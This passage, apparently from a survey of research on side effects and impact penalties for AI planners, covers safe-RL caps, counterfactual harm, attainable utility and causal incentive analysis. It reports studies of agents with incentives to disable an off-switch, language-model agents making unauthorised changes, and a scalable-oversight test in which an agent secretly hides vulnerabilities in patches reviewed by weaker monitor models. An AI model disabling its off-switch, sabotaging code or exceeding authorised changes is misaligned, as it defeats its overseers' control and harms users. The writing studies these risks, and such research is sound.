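| Average: E[c] ≤ 0.35 | bribe with probability 0.47 | 5.03 |
| High probability: P(c > 0.35) ≤ 0.1 | bribe with probability 0.1 | 2.65 |
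| Certainty: P(c ≤ 0.35) = 1 | do nothing | 2 |

Over many steps, a cap on the expected number of unsafe steps also caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, because that probability is at most the expected number. If only the probability is capped, the expected number can still be much higher. For example, if one run in a hundred contains fifty unsafe steps and the rest contain none, the probability of a violation is only 0.01 but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that a suitable cap on cumulative cost can imply a probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

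A policy can also meet a cap on expected damage even though many of its runs exceed that cap. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) considers a process with two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. If expected damage is capped at 5, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage averages 5, but about a third of runs do more damage than that, and 13% do more than twice as much. A policy that goes left five times and then stops earns the same average reward and does exactly 5 units of damage in every run. This policy would satisfy the cap even if it had to hold with certainty, but it has to keep track of how much more damage it is allowed to do.

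Castellano and colleagues also work out the smallest budget with which a planner can be certain of staying within its limit after taking action a in state s:

k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [1 if damage can occur on the way to s′, otherwise 0, plus the smallest k*(s′, a′) over the next actions a′]

The formula takes the worst case over everything that could happen, so if every available action, including doing nothing, carries even a tiny chance of damage, the smallest workable budget is at least 1. This is normal in a noisy world. Suppose the inspector starts with an unfavourable opinion and any change in it counts as damage. The opinion turns favourable one time in five even if the firm does nothing, so no policy satisfies a budget of zero.

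The planner only needs to know which kinds of damage are possible, not how probable each one is. This makes the smallest budget comparatively easy to learn, but rare damage still takes many samples to discover. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least μ, then for a process with |S| states and |A| actions, (1/μ) · log(2|S|²|A|/δ) samples of each action in each state are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, to find every possible outcome. With 100 states, 10 actions, μ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 15,200 samples of each action in each state. A simulator can supply them, but collecting them in the real world would mean repeatedly taking harmful actions, such as bribing inspectors.

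### Changes that happen and changes that the planner causes

The zero budget failed because it counted every change in the opinion, whatever caused it. A constraint of this kind can hold the planner responsible for events it had no part in, and it rewards the planner for preventing them. With a budget of 0.1 on the probability that the opinion turns favourable, the firm would have to push this probability below its natural rate of 0.2, perhaps by denouncing its own building. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) explains that unavoidable violations also destabilise learning under the Lagrangian method, because the algorithm keeps raising the penalty for them.

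Their remedy is to count only what the planner makes worse, compared with a default policy such as braking the vehicle. They consider three ways to compare the two. One requires the planner's average violation over all starting points to be no higher than the default's. The problem then always has a solution, but the planner may do needless harm in one situation if it is safer than the default in another. A stricter version compares expected violations separately in each state the planner visits, but still averages over chance events within that state.

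The strictest version is counterfactual. It replays the same chance events under the default policy and counts only the harm that would not otherwise have occurred:

harm = E[max(0, violation under the planner's policy − violation under the default policy with the same noise)]

Vaskov and colleagues then require this harm to be zero. For a protected opinion, the harm would be the probability that the opinion changes and would not have changed under the default. Suppose a firm's action left the approval rate at 0.2 but randomly reselected which inspectors approve. A comparison of averages would show no effect. The counterfactual comparison would give 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the share of inspectors who approve but would have refused without the action.

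Vaskov and colleagues found that their constraints produced safer policies than existing methods in simulations of a rover on roads of uncertain friction and of a tractor-trailer parking. They could easily replay the noise because they had direct access to it in the simulator. Outside a simulator, a designer would need an acceptable default policy and a structural causal model good enough to infer the noise from what happened. A zero limit on harm is always feasible, since the planner can follow the default. In the permit example, however, this limit again leaves the firm with nothing to do, because it rules out the repair along with the bribe.

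### Asking which variables are off limits

So far the designers have known which variables to protect. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, study a planner that has only part of this information. It describes each state by a list of features, such as the position of a box or whether a door is open, and sorts them into three groups. Free features may change, locked features may not, and unknown features are those the user has not mentioned. Until the user says otherwise, the planner treats unknown features as locked. It uses the linear programme above with a zero budget, setting x(s, a) = 0 for every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

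The resulting plan may be absurdly roundabout, or there may be no plan at all, so the planner can ask the user about unknown features. To avoid tedious questions, it first works out which answers could matter:

1. Find the best plan with no unknown features locked, and note which unknown features it changes. These are relevant.
2. Lock some subset of the relevant features, find the best plan again, and add any further features that it changes to the relevant ones.
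3. Repeat until every subset has been dealt with and no new features turn up.

In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route dirties a carpet. With the carpet locked, the best plan is to move a box and open a door. If that box is also locked, the best plan is to move a second box, and if both boxes are locked, it is to walk around them. Only the carpet, the two boxes and the door are relevant, because no best plan changes a third box or another door. The number of subsets doubles with each relevant feature, but a pruning rule lets the algorithm skip 11 of the 16 here.

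The planner may then ask one question about at most k features. It picks the question by minimax regret. For each candidate question it imagines the true answers, and the alternative question, that would make it most sorry to have asked this one, and it chooses the candidate for which this worst regret is smallest:

regret of question q = max over q′ and C of [u(q′, C) − u(q, C)]

C is the set of unknown features that are actually free, and u(q, C) is the value of the best safe plan after the planner has asked q. In an invented example, the safe route takes 10 minutes, the route over the carpet takes 4, and the route past a box takes 7. The planner can ask about either the carpet or the box, but not both. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the box is free, so it takes the 10-minute route instead of the 7-minute one and loses 3 minutes. If it asks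 about the box, the worst case is that the box is locked and the carpet is free, and it loses 6 minutes. It should ask about the carpet because the worst-case loss is smaller.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets, all of unknown status. Like exhaustive search, it always found a question with the smallest possible worst-case regret, but it needed much less computation than exhaustive search as k grew. A greedy method that builds the question step by step did nearly as well when k was small. It did worst relative to the other two on questions about four features when all ten were relevant. The choice of method made little difference when the planner could ask about almost everything. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case in which the planner starts without a safe plan and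 must find one, or prove that none exists, with the fewest expected questions.

This is a sensible way to deal with a user's forgetfulness, although it requires a complete and correct model of the world. The permit example shows how much depends on the choice of features. Letting the firm's planner change the inspector's opinion allows the bribe, while forbidding that change also rules out the repair. A better list would include the inspector's bank balance and the newspapers' coverage. Locking those two features and freeing the opinion would leave the repair as the best plan, but the protection would then depend on someone writing a suitable list. Zhang and colleagues also allow finer answers, such as that a door may be open for a while if the robot closes it again, but these greatly increase the number of plans to compare.

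### Whether constraints survive a change of environment

How well a planner keeps to a cap depends on how accurately it estimates its own effects. Suppose it learned its policy with an inspector whose chance of approving rises by only 0.35 after a bribe. It could bribe every time and stay within the cap. With the inspector in the permit example, the same policy would raise the chance of approval by 0.75, more than twice what the cap allows.

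Two older methods are the background to recent tests. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation, which changes the policy in small steps and checks each step against a linear approximation of the cost. It works on large problems but does not guarantee that the final policy meets the constraint. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding, which blocks unsafe actions with a filter between the policy and the world, without changing the policy. Early shields relied on rules written in formal logic or on known dynamics.

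Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight constrained algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on nine others, whose bodies responded differently. The aim was to keep blood glucose in the target range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. The table shows four of the eight algorithms.

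| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian price | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average with the training patient but missed both with the new patients, losing between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed with the training patient. Training on only one patient made this a hard test, and training on a more varied group might have narrowed the gap.

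Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that forecasts each patient's glucose from recent readings and steers the policy away from actions with dangerous forecasts. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the shield raised time in range by 13.5 points for constrained policy optimisation and by 14.2 for PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. The gains were smaller for type 1 patients, at 4.7 and 8.1 points. For type 2 patients without pumps, the shield made glucose levels more erratic under three of the algorithms. A shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield, because its corrections overshot and needed further correction.

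Other results are better, but under narrower conditions. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) proves that a planner can adapt safely to a new environment if it comes from the same distribution as the training environments. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated running robot trained under random disturbances stayed below its cap when tested under different, smaller ones (1.5 against 2.0 in training). *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) reports the fewest violations in a changing environment when the constraints adapt to current and predicted conditions.

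The predictive shield also has a guarantee. Suppose its forecasts overestimate glucose by more than a margin ε with probability at most α, and it permits only actions whose forecasts stay at least ε above the lower limit. Then each permitted action keeps glucose above that limit with probability at least 1 − α over the forecast period. The change of patient therefore affects the guarantee only by changing how accurate the forecasts are. The forecasts adapt to differences that show up in recent readings, but Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate them. A shield protecting an inspector's opinion would need similarly reliable forecasts of how that opinion responds to repairs, payments and newspaper stories, including ones the planner has never tried.

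## Penalising changes to a protected variable

Instead of capping the change in a protected variable, designers can put a fixed price λ on it, so that a large enough gain can still justify the change. The planner then maximises

reward − λ · d(actual state, baseline state)

where d is some measure of distance.

Armstrong and Levinstein made an early proposal of this kind in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). They give a powerful AI system the objective u − μR, where u measures its success at the task, R measures its impact on the world and μ has the same role as λ. They put an upper bound on u but none on R, so no success at the task could outweigh an enormous impact. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever switches the system on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists a similar penalty among possible remedies for side effects, alongside a limited budget of impact.

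One of their measures uses a long list of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for all of them together, the impact is

R = max over v of |P(V = v | switched on) − P(V = v | never switched on)|

Armstrong and Levinstein would use millions or billions of variables, hoping that a system could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The individual variables, such as one describing Io, need not matter to anyone. A designer with one protected variable can apply the same formula to that variable alone, but then the choice of variable matters a good deal. In the permit example, the inspector's opinion has two values, so the formula reduces to the change in the probability of a favourable opinion.

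A penalty is more flexible than a prohibition. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that would break a vase to save a few steps with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes rules out the omelette, even if someone wants it very much. A suitable penalty is small enough that the robot still makes the omelette, but large enough that it doesn't break the vase to save a few steps.

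### What the change is measured against

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but the planner is then penalised for every change since it began, whether or not it caused the change. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state can't be restored, so a planner whose task has nothing to do with the sushi has a reason to take the dish off the belt. They call this interference.

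A penalty can give the firm that wants a permit the same reason to denounce its own building as a tight cap did. Suppose the inspector starts with an unfavourable opinion, and a denunciation lowers the firm's payoff by 0.5 and ensures that the opinion stays unfavourable. Denouncing the building is worth −0.5 whatever the penalty, while doing nothing is worth 2 − 0.2λ. If λ is above 12.5, the firm denounces its own building.

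The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the planner had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the planner has no reason to interfere. But it may have a reason to undo its own good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, the planner earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. After collecting its reward, the planner puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. A firm that had repaired its building and received its permit would likewise continue to be penalised for the inspector's good opinion, and would have a reason to spread doubts about a sound building.

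Krakovna and colleagues tested both cases in small grid worlds, scoring the desired behaviour as 1 and the undesired behaviour as 0. Without any penalty, the planner scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three distance measures they tried scored 0 in the sushi world. With inaction as the baseline, several versions scored 0 in the vase world. A badly chosen baseline was therefore worse than no penalty, even though they had picked the best of eight values of λ for each version using the score hidden from the planner.

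The remedy they adopted, the stepwise inaction baseline, comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, from the planner's current state. The planner is penalised once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it later. However, this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the planner drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, it would break even if the planner did nothing at that step. Both methods therefore take the state after the action and the state after doing nothing, simulate the future from each with the planner inactive, and compare the results.

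Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues describe a gap that this still leaves in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). A planner must open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The planner is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the planner leaves the door open. Under the inaction baseline it would close the door, so they recommended that baseline over the stepwise one they had favoured in 2018.

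I doubt that either recommendation can be right in general.

When a planner closes the door or puts the vase back on the belt, it is undoing its own effect. The two cases differ only in whether the designers wanted that effect, and a baseline contains no information about what they wanted. Under the stepwise baseline, a firm that had planted a false newspaper story would have no reason to correct it. Under the inaction baseline, the firm would have a reason to correct the story, but it would have the same reason to discredit a true story it had planted.

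"Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. If a car on a winding road would crash when the planner does nothing, the stepwise baseline compares each action with a crash, and so does not penalise the planner for spilling coffee over the seats. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace the open problems of these penalties to basic design decisions. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still found low impact hard to define formally.

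### How the change is measured

Counting the features that differ from the baseline makes no distinction between moving a box and wedging it in a corner for ever. Most proposals instead measure what the planner could still do afterwards. Let N be the number of steps that the planner needs to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

which is 1 if the planner is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The simplest distance is 1 − R(actual; baseline), the difficulty of getting back. It reaches its maximum after a single irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one.

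Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s))

Suppose a world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and γ = 1. If pushing a box into a corner leaves four states reachable and pushing it sideways leaves eight, relative reachability gives distances of 0.6 and 0.2. The simpler measure gives 1 for both because neither push is reversible. In a grid world with such a box, an agent penalised using the simpler measure scored 0 with every baseline, while one penalised using relative reachability scored close to 1.

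Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the planner could expect to earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The planner then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The auxiliary goals can be random because breaking equipment or spilling paint interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers should have written down. Relative reachability is roughly the special case in which each state has one auxiliary goal, reaching that state, and the penalty counts only losses in the ability to reach it.

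Turner and colleagues penalise gains in the planner's ability to pursue goals as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not deter a planner from disabling its off-switch. Doing so lets it pursue nearly every goal better than if it were switched off. They tested the effect of counting gains and the choice of baseline in five grid worlds, with 30 random goals and λ = 0.67. All four versions below avoided trapping a crate and bumping into a person, but their results differed in the other three worlds.

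| Version of the penalty | Leaves the off-switch alone | Does not undo its task | Does not interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, gains and losses | yes | yes | yes |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction, gains and losses | yes | no | yes |
| Starting state, gains and losses | no | yes | no |

Five random goals were enough to protect the crate. The penalty also had a sharp threshold at λ = 1, above which the planner never finished the task. Reaching the target ended the run, which reduced every Qᵢ to zero and made the fraction in the formula equal to 1, so finishing was worth 1 − λ.

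The future-tasks method turns the penalty into a reward for leaving the world fit for whatever job comes next. If F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from state s, the planner receives an extra

β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

where β sets the importance of future tasks, and D(s) is 1 at the end of the run and 1 − γ before that. On its own this produces interference, since uneaten sushi is useful for future tasks that involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore replace Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′), where s′ is the inaction baseline, so the planner earns nothing for keeping a task easier than it would have been by default.

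They also define interference formally. A planner has an incentive to interfere if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the reward for the current task is set to zero. They prove that the corrected reward creates no such incentive in a deterministic world, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability. In their experiments, a planner with an exactly computed reward took the sushi in every run without the correction and never with it. With a neural-network approximation of the reward, it interfered 0.64 times per run on average without the correction and 0.05 times with it. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, a planner rewarded only for reversibility caused two side effects per run, as many as a planner with no extra reward. The exact future-tasks method caused none, and the approximation caused 0.53 per run. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of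 memory.

### Penalties on named variables

Any of these measures can cover a protected variable Z instead of the whole state. Relative reachability would average, over the values of Z, how easily the planner could still bring about each one. For attainable utility, the auxiliary goals would all concern Z. Turner and colleagues suggest something close to this, in which a planner first learns to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then keeps those skills as auxiliary goals and is penalised for anything that affects them. In the future-tasks method, F would include only tasks that involve Z. Restricting the measure to Z takes much less computation, because full relative reachability compares every pair of states, while an opinion with two values needs only two quantities.

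All three penalties measure the planner's power over Z rather than Z itself. Suppose a planner can persuade the inspector of either opinion. After a bribe it could still bring about either one, so with γ = 1 the relative reachability penalty is zero. With γ below 1, the planner is penalised only for the time it would take to change the opinion back, so a more persuasive planner is penalised less. A planner might also keep its own measured abilities constant by building a second agent to act for it. For an opinion, the plain change in probability seems a better measure.

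### The permit example under a penalty

With doing nothing as the baseline, let the penalty be λ times the change in the probability of a favourable opinion:

value of a = expected utility of a − λ · |P(Z is favourable | do(a)) − 0.2|

| Action | Value | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | 6 − 0.70λ | 6 | 3.2 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Bribe the inspector | 8.5 − 0.75λ | 8.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
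| Run a press campaign | 7 − 0.65λ | 7 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Three comparisons settle what the planner does:

- The bribe beats doing nothing if 8.5 − 0.75λ > 2, which means λ < 6.5 / 0.75, or about 8.67.
- The bribe beats the campaign if 8.5 − 0.75λ > 7 − 0.65λ, which means λ < 15.
- The campaign beats the repair if 7 − 0.65λ > 6 − 0.70λ, which is true for every λ ≥ 0.

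The planner therefore bribes the inspector while λ is below 8.67 and does nothing above it. No value of λ makes it choose the repair. Penalising the square of the change, or any other increasing function of it, would not help, because the campaign is worth more than the repair and changes the opinion less.

Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the planner does something useful, which would reduce the risk of deploying a planner that is too bold. Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered this procedure and thought it unsafe. The designers might lower λ through a million settings at which the system does nothing, and the next setting might take them past the safe range. There may also be no safe range, as in the permit example, where the planner's first action as λ falls is to offer a bribe.

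The penalty fails here because it treats helpful and harmful influence alike. Armstrong and Levinstein get useful work from a low-impact system by exempting one channel, such as the message it sends, which they hold fixed in the comparison. The firm's designers could exempt the building by comparing the inspector's opinion after each action with the opinion the inspector would have formed of a building in the same condition if the firm had done nothing else. The repair then incurs no penalty and keeps its value of 6, while the other penalties stay the same. The repair beats the campaign once λ exceeds 1.54 and the bribe once λ exceeds 3.33. But the penalty no longer protects against influence through the exempt channel, so if plastering over a crack counts as changing the building's condition, the firm can deceive the inspector without penalty.

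Another approach is to penalise harm instead of change. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) subtracts λ times the expected harm, measured against a default action, and applies this to agents that manage an investment for a client, Alice. One available action always increases her return. An agent that penalises risk never chooses it at any λ, because its objective doesn't distinguish losses the agent causes from those that would have occurred anyway. The agent that penalises harm never lowers her expected return. *Be Considerate* (2021) similarly has a planner weigh the future welfare and agency of other people, on the grounds that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. These methods can distinguish a repair from a bribe, but only if somebody specifies what counts as harm. This is easy enough for Alice's money, but for a person's political opinions it means ranking the opinions,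 which a plain prohibition was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Attainable utility in a larger world

Grid worlds with a few dozen states show what a penalty encourages, but give little evidence of whether it works at scale. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours and small disturbances can spread. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained planners in SafeLife to build patterns of grey cells or remove red ones. The task reward did not depend on the green patterns nearby. The side-effect score was the distance between the green cells' positions at the end of a run and the positions they would have had if the planner had done nothing.

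The penalty used a single auxiliary reward, which was learned rather than designed by hand. The planner first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number, which served as the reward. The planner then spent a million steps learning to maximise this reward and 3.9 million learning the task, during which λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

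| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A planner penalised for every changed cell caused fewer side effects than one using attainable utility in two of the three tasks without random changes, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward, because the penalty also counted changes it hadn't caused.

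These are good results for a penalty that does not refer specifically to green cells, but they varied between test rounds and with the settings. In a second round of tests on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results, which Turner and colleagues had not expected. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the planner more cautious, and raising it further made it stop moving. Turner and colleagues also evaluated the planners in the environments used for training. A designer who knew that the green cells mattered could have penalised changes to them directly, so the experiment is mostly relevant to variables that nobody thought to name.

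### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models now cause side effects in ordinary office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it was still 8.4% in unambiguous tasks that contained a trap. The test compares an agent's changes with what the user authorised, so a requested change doesn't count against the agent, however large.

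*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one another, including "trap" favours that can harm an absent team. Penalising that harm reduced the rate of harm among trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesting agents' success fell by the same amount. Although the penalty applied only to harm to a specified party, some of the added safety came from agents helping less.

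*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does not use λ. It ranks several objectives in strict order and puts an attainable-utility term above the task, so no amount of task reward can compensate for a larger impact. If that term measured the change in the inspector's opinion, the firm would do nothing.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep λ but let it adjust during use. Several weaker models score each action that a stronger agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores of a cautious default action. After each decision, the method updates

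λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is the harm just observed, between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm that the designers will accept, and η is the step size. They prove that the average harm approaches α or less, whatever situations arise. The proof relies on a threshold for λ above which the agent always takes the default action:

max over a of [U(a) − U(default)] / penalty(a)

In the permit example this is 6.5 / 0.75, the familiar 8.67.

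One test of the method used 300 real software issues. For each issue, the agent wrote three patches of increasing thoroughness, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models reviewed the patches. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0% of the issues and let through a vulnerability in 55.0% of cases, while always choosing the simplest solved 12.0% and let through none. With a target of 5% for vulnerabilities, the method let one through in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the issues, keeping about a seventh of the possible gain. It did better in a text adventure game with ethical choices, where, with a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and the agent's reward stayed about the same.

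In the permit example, suppose that each bribe counts as a harm of 1 and doing nothing as 0. λ rises by η(1 − α) after each bribe and falls by ηα after each application for which the firm does nothing. λ ends up hovering around 8.67, and the firm bribes the inspector for a share α of its applications, or one in ten if α = 0.1. The guarantee holds, but the planner still never chooses the repair. The update also works only if somebody finds out about each bribe, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many realistic settings such feedback is sparse or comes from a fallible judge.

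## Finding which variables a planner has reason to control

Caps and penalties limit what a planner does to a protected variable, whatever its reason, while incentive analysis examines why the planner would change a variable. It uses a causal graph of the planner's situation to identify which variables a planner that pursues its goal well might try to change, often before anyone has assigned numbers to the graph. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls such analysis descriptive because it identifies the incentives a system already has. The analysis doesn't restrict the planner by itself, but designers who want a means restriction need to know which variables the planner could use as means.

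### A causal graph with a decision in it

In a causal influence diagram, utility nodes represent what the planner is trying to maximise. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information link, meaning the planner observes that variable before it chooses. Every other arrow means what it does in an ordinary causal graph. The diagrams are still in use, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which formalises its problem with them.

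The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and tries to maximise clicks. Its arrows are:

- original opinions → model of original opinions → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

We can add two invented variables to the example. The recommender observes the number of the server that handles the request (server number → posts), and that number affects nothing else. The posts also affect the user's bedtime (posts → bedtime), which does not affect clicks.

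A structural causal influence model gives every node except the decision a mechanism and some noise. The decision's mechanism is the policy π, a function that maps the planner's observations, and perhaps some private randomness, to a decision. Adding a policy makes the model an ordinary structural causal model, so do(X = x) and counterfactuals work as usual. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility, E_π[U].

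### Variables the planner would gain from setting

A variable X has positive value of control if the planner could expect more utility by choosing X's mechanism as well as its own policy:

max over π of E_π[U] < max over π and g of E_π[U with g as X's mechanism]

The new mechanism g may use only the inputs that the old one had. In the permit example, the planner's best action, the bribe, is worth 8.5. If the planner could set the inspector's opinion to favourable directly, it would do nothing else and get 10. Control of the opinion is therefore worth 1.5.

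The first step of the graphical test is to delete every useless information link. A link is useless if, given the decision and the other observations, its observation tells the planner nothing about the utility its decision can affect. The second step is to check whether a directed path remains from X to a utility node. If one does, X passes. The server number fails because its only path to clicks runs through a useless link. The original opinions pass, although the recommender cannot change them. The model of those opinions also passes, because a more accurate model could help the recommender choose posts.

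This makes value of control a poor guide to what a planner will do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes a similar distinction for an agent with a settled goal that people might override. If the agent can make an override less likely without giving up more than it gains, it has an incentive to do so. If it can't, it has only what Clark calls a "regret".

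### Variables through which the decision affects utility

An instrumental control incentive requires that the planner can affect X as well as that X matters. Let X_d be the value that X would have taken, with the same noise, if the decision had been d. Let U(X_d) be the utility when X takes that value but everything else responds to the decision the planner actually made. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, some observation o and some alternative decision d give

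E_π*[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E_π*[U | o]

In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain when a planner has an incentive to control a variable X. They imagine two copies of the planner's decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, the planner has the incentive.

In the permit example, suppose the firm still pays the bribe, but the inspector's opinion is what it would have been if the firm had done nothing. Expected utility falls from 8.5 to 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1, so the firm has an instrumental control incentive on the opinion. The test of whether Mia used Ben's alarm as a means involves the same kind of comparison.

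The formula contains "≠" rather than "<", though, so a variable can have an instrumental control incentive without being a means. Suppose the posts that attract the most clicks also tire the user, and tired users click less. Holding tiredness at a lower level would raise utility, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on tiredness, even though tiredness lowers its utility and isn't a means of raising it. Anyone who uses this concept to write a means restriction should check the direction of the difference.

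The graphical test is whether a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path runs from the decision to X, X_d always equals X, and if none runs from X to a utility node, changing X doesn't affect utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal. Conversely, if there is such a path, it is easy to construct a model with the incentive. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1, but holding X at the value it would have under decision 0 reduces utility to 0.

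In the recommender's diagram, influenced opinions and clicks pass this test. *Agent Incentives* suggests how the incentive to influence opinions might work: more emotional users may be easier to predict, so posts that stir strong emotions could lead to more clicks later.

Like caps and penalties, the test does not distinguish honest from dishonest influence. Suppose the firm could only repair the building or do nothing. If the opinion is held at what it would have been without the repair, the value of the repair falls from 6 to 10 × 0.2 − 3 = −1. The firm therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the opinion, even though it can only improve the opinion by fixing the fault.

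### The change of name, and effects without a motive

In 2020, Carey and colleagues called this a "control incentive" and proposed a way to remove it from the recommender. Armstrong and Gorman argued in their post *Counterfactual control incentives* that this method could fail if used naively. In the comments, one of the researchers behind the concept agreed that a planner may still influence a variable as a side effect, even without a control incentive. The version published in 2021 therefore renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect.

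A recommender could change users' opinions even if doing so did not increase its utility, because the posts a user is most likely to click on today could also be the most persuasive ones.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, added a third concept to cover such cases. It requires a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c. Let X_π and X_π′ be the values of X under two policies with the same noise. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy π gives

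δ(X_π, X_π′) > c

for at least one setting of the noise. The graphical test is a directed path from the decision to X and another from the decision to a utility node, which need not pass through X. The path to utility matters because, if the decision could not affect utility, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline.

The table shows which incentives the recommender's diagram allows.

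| Variable | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server number | no | no | no |
| Original opinions | possible | no | no |
| Model of original opinions | possible | no | no |
| Influenced opinions | possible | possible | possible |
| Clicks | possible | possible | possible |
| Bedtime | no | no | possible |

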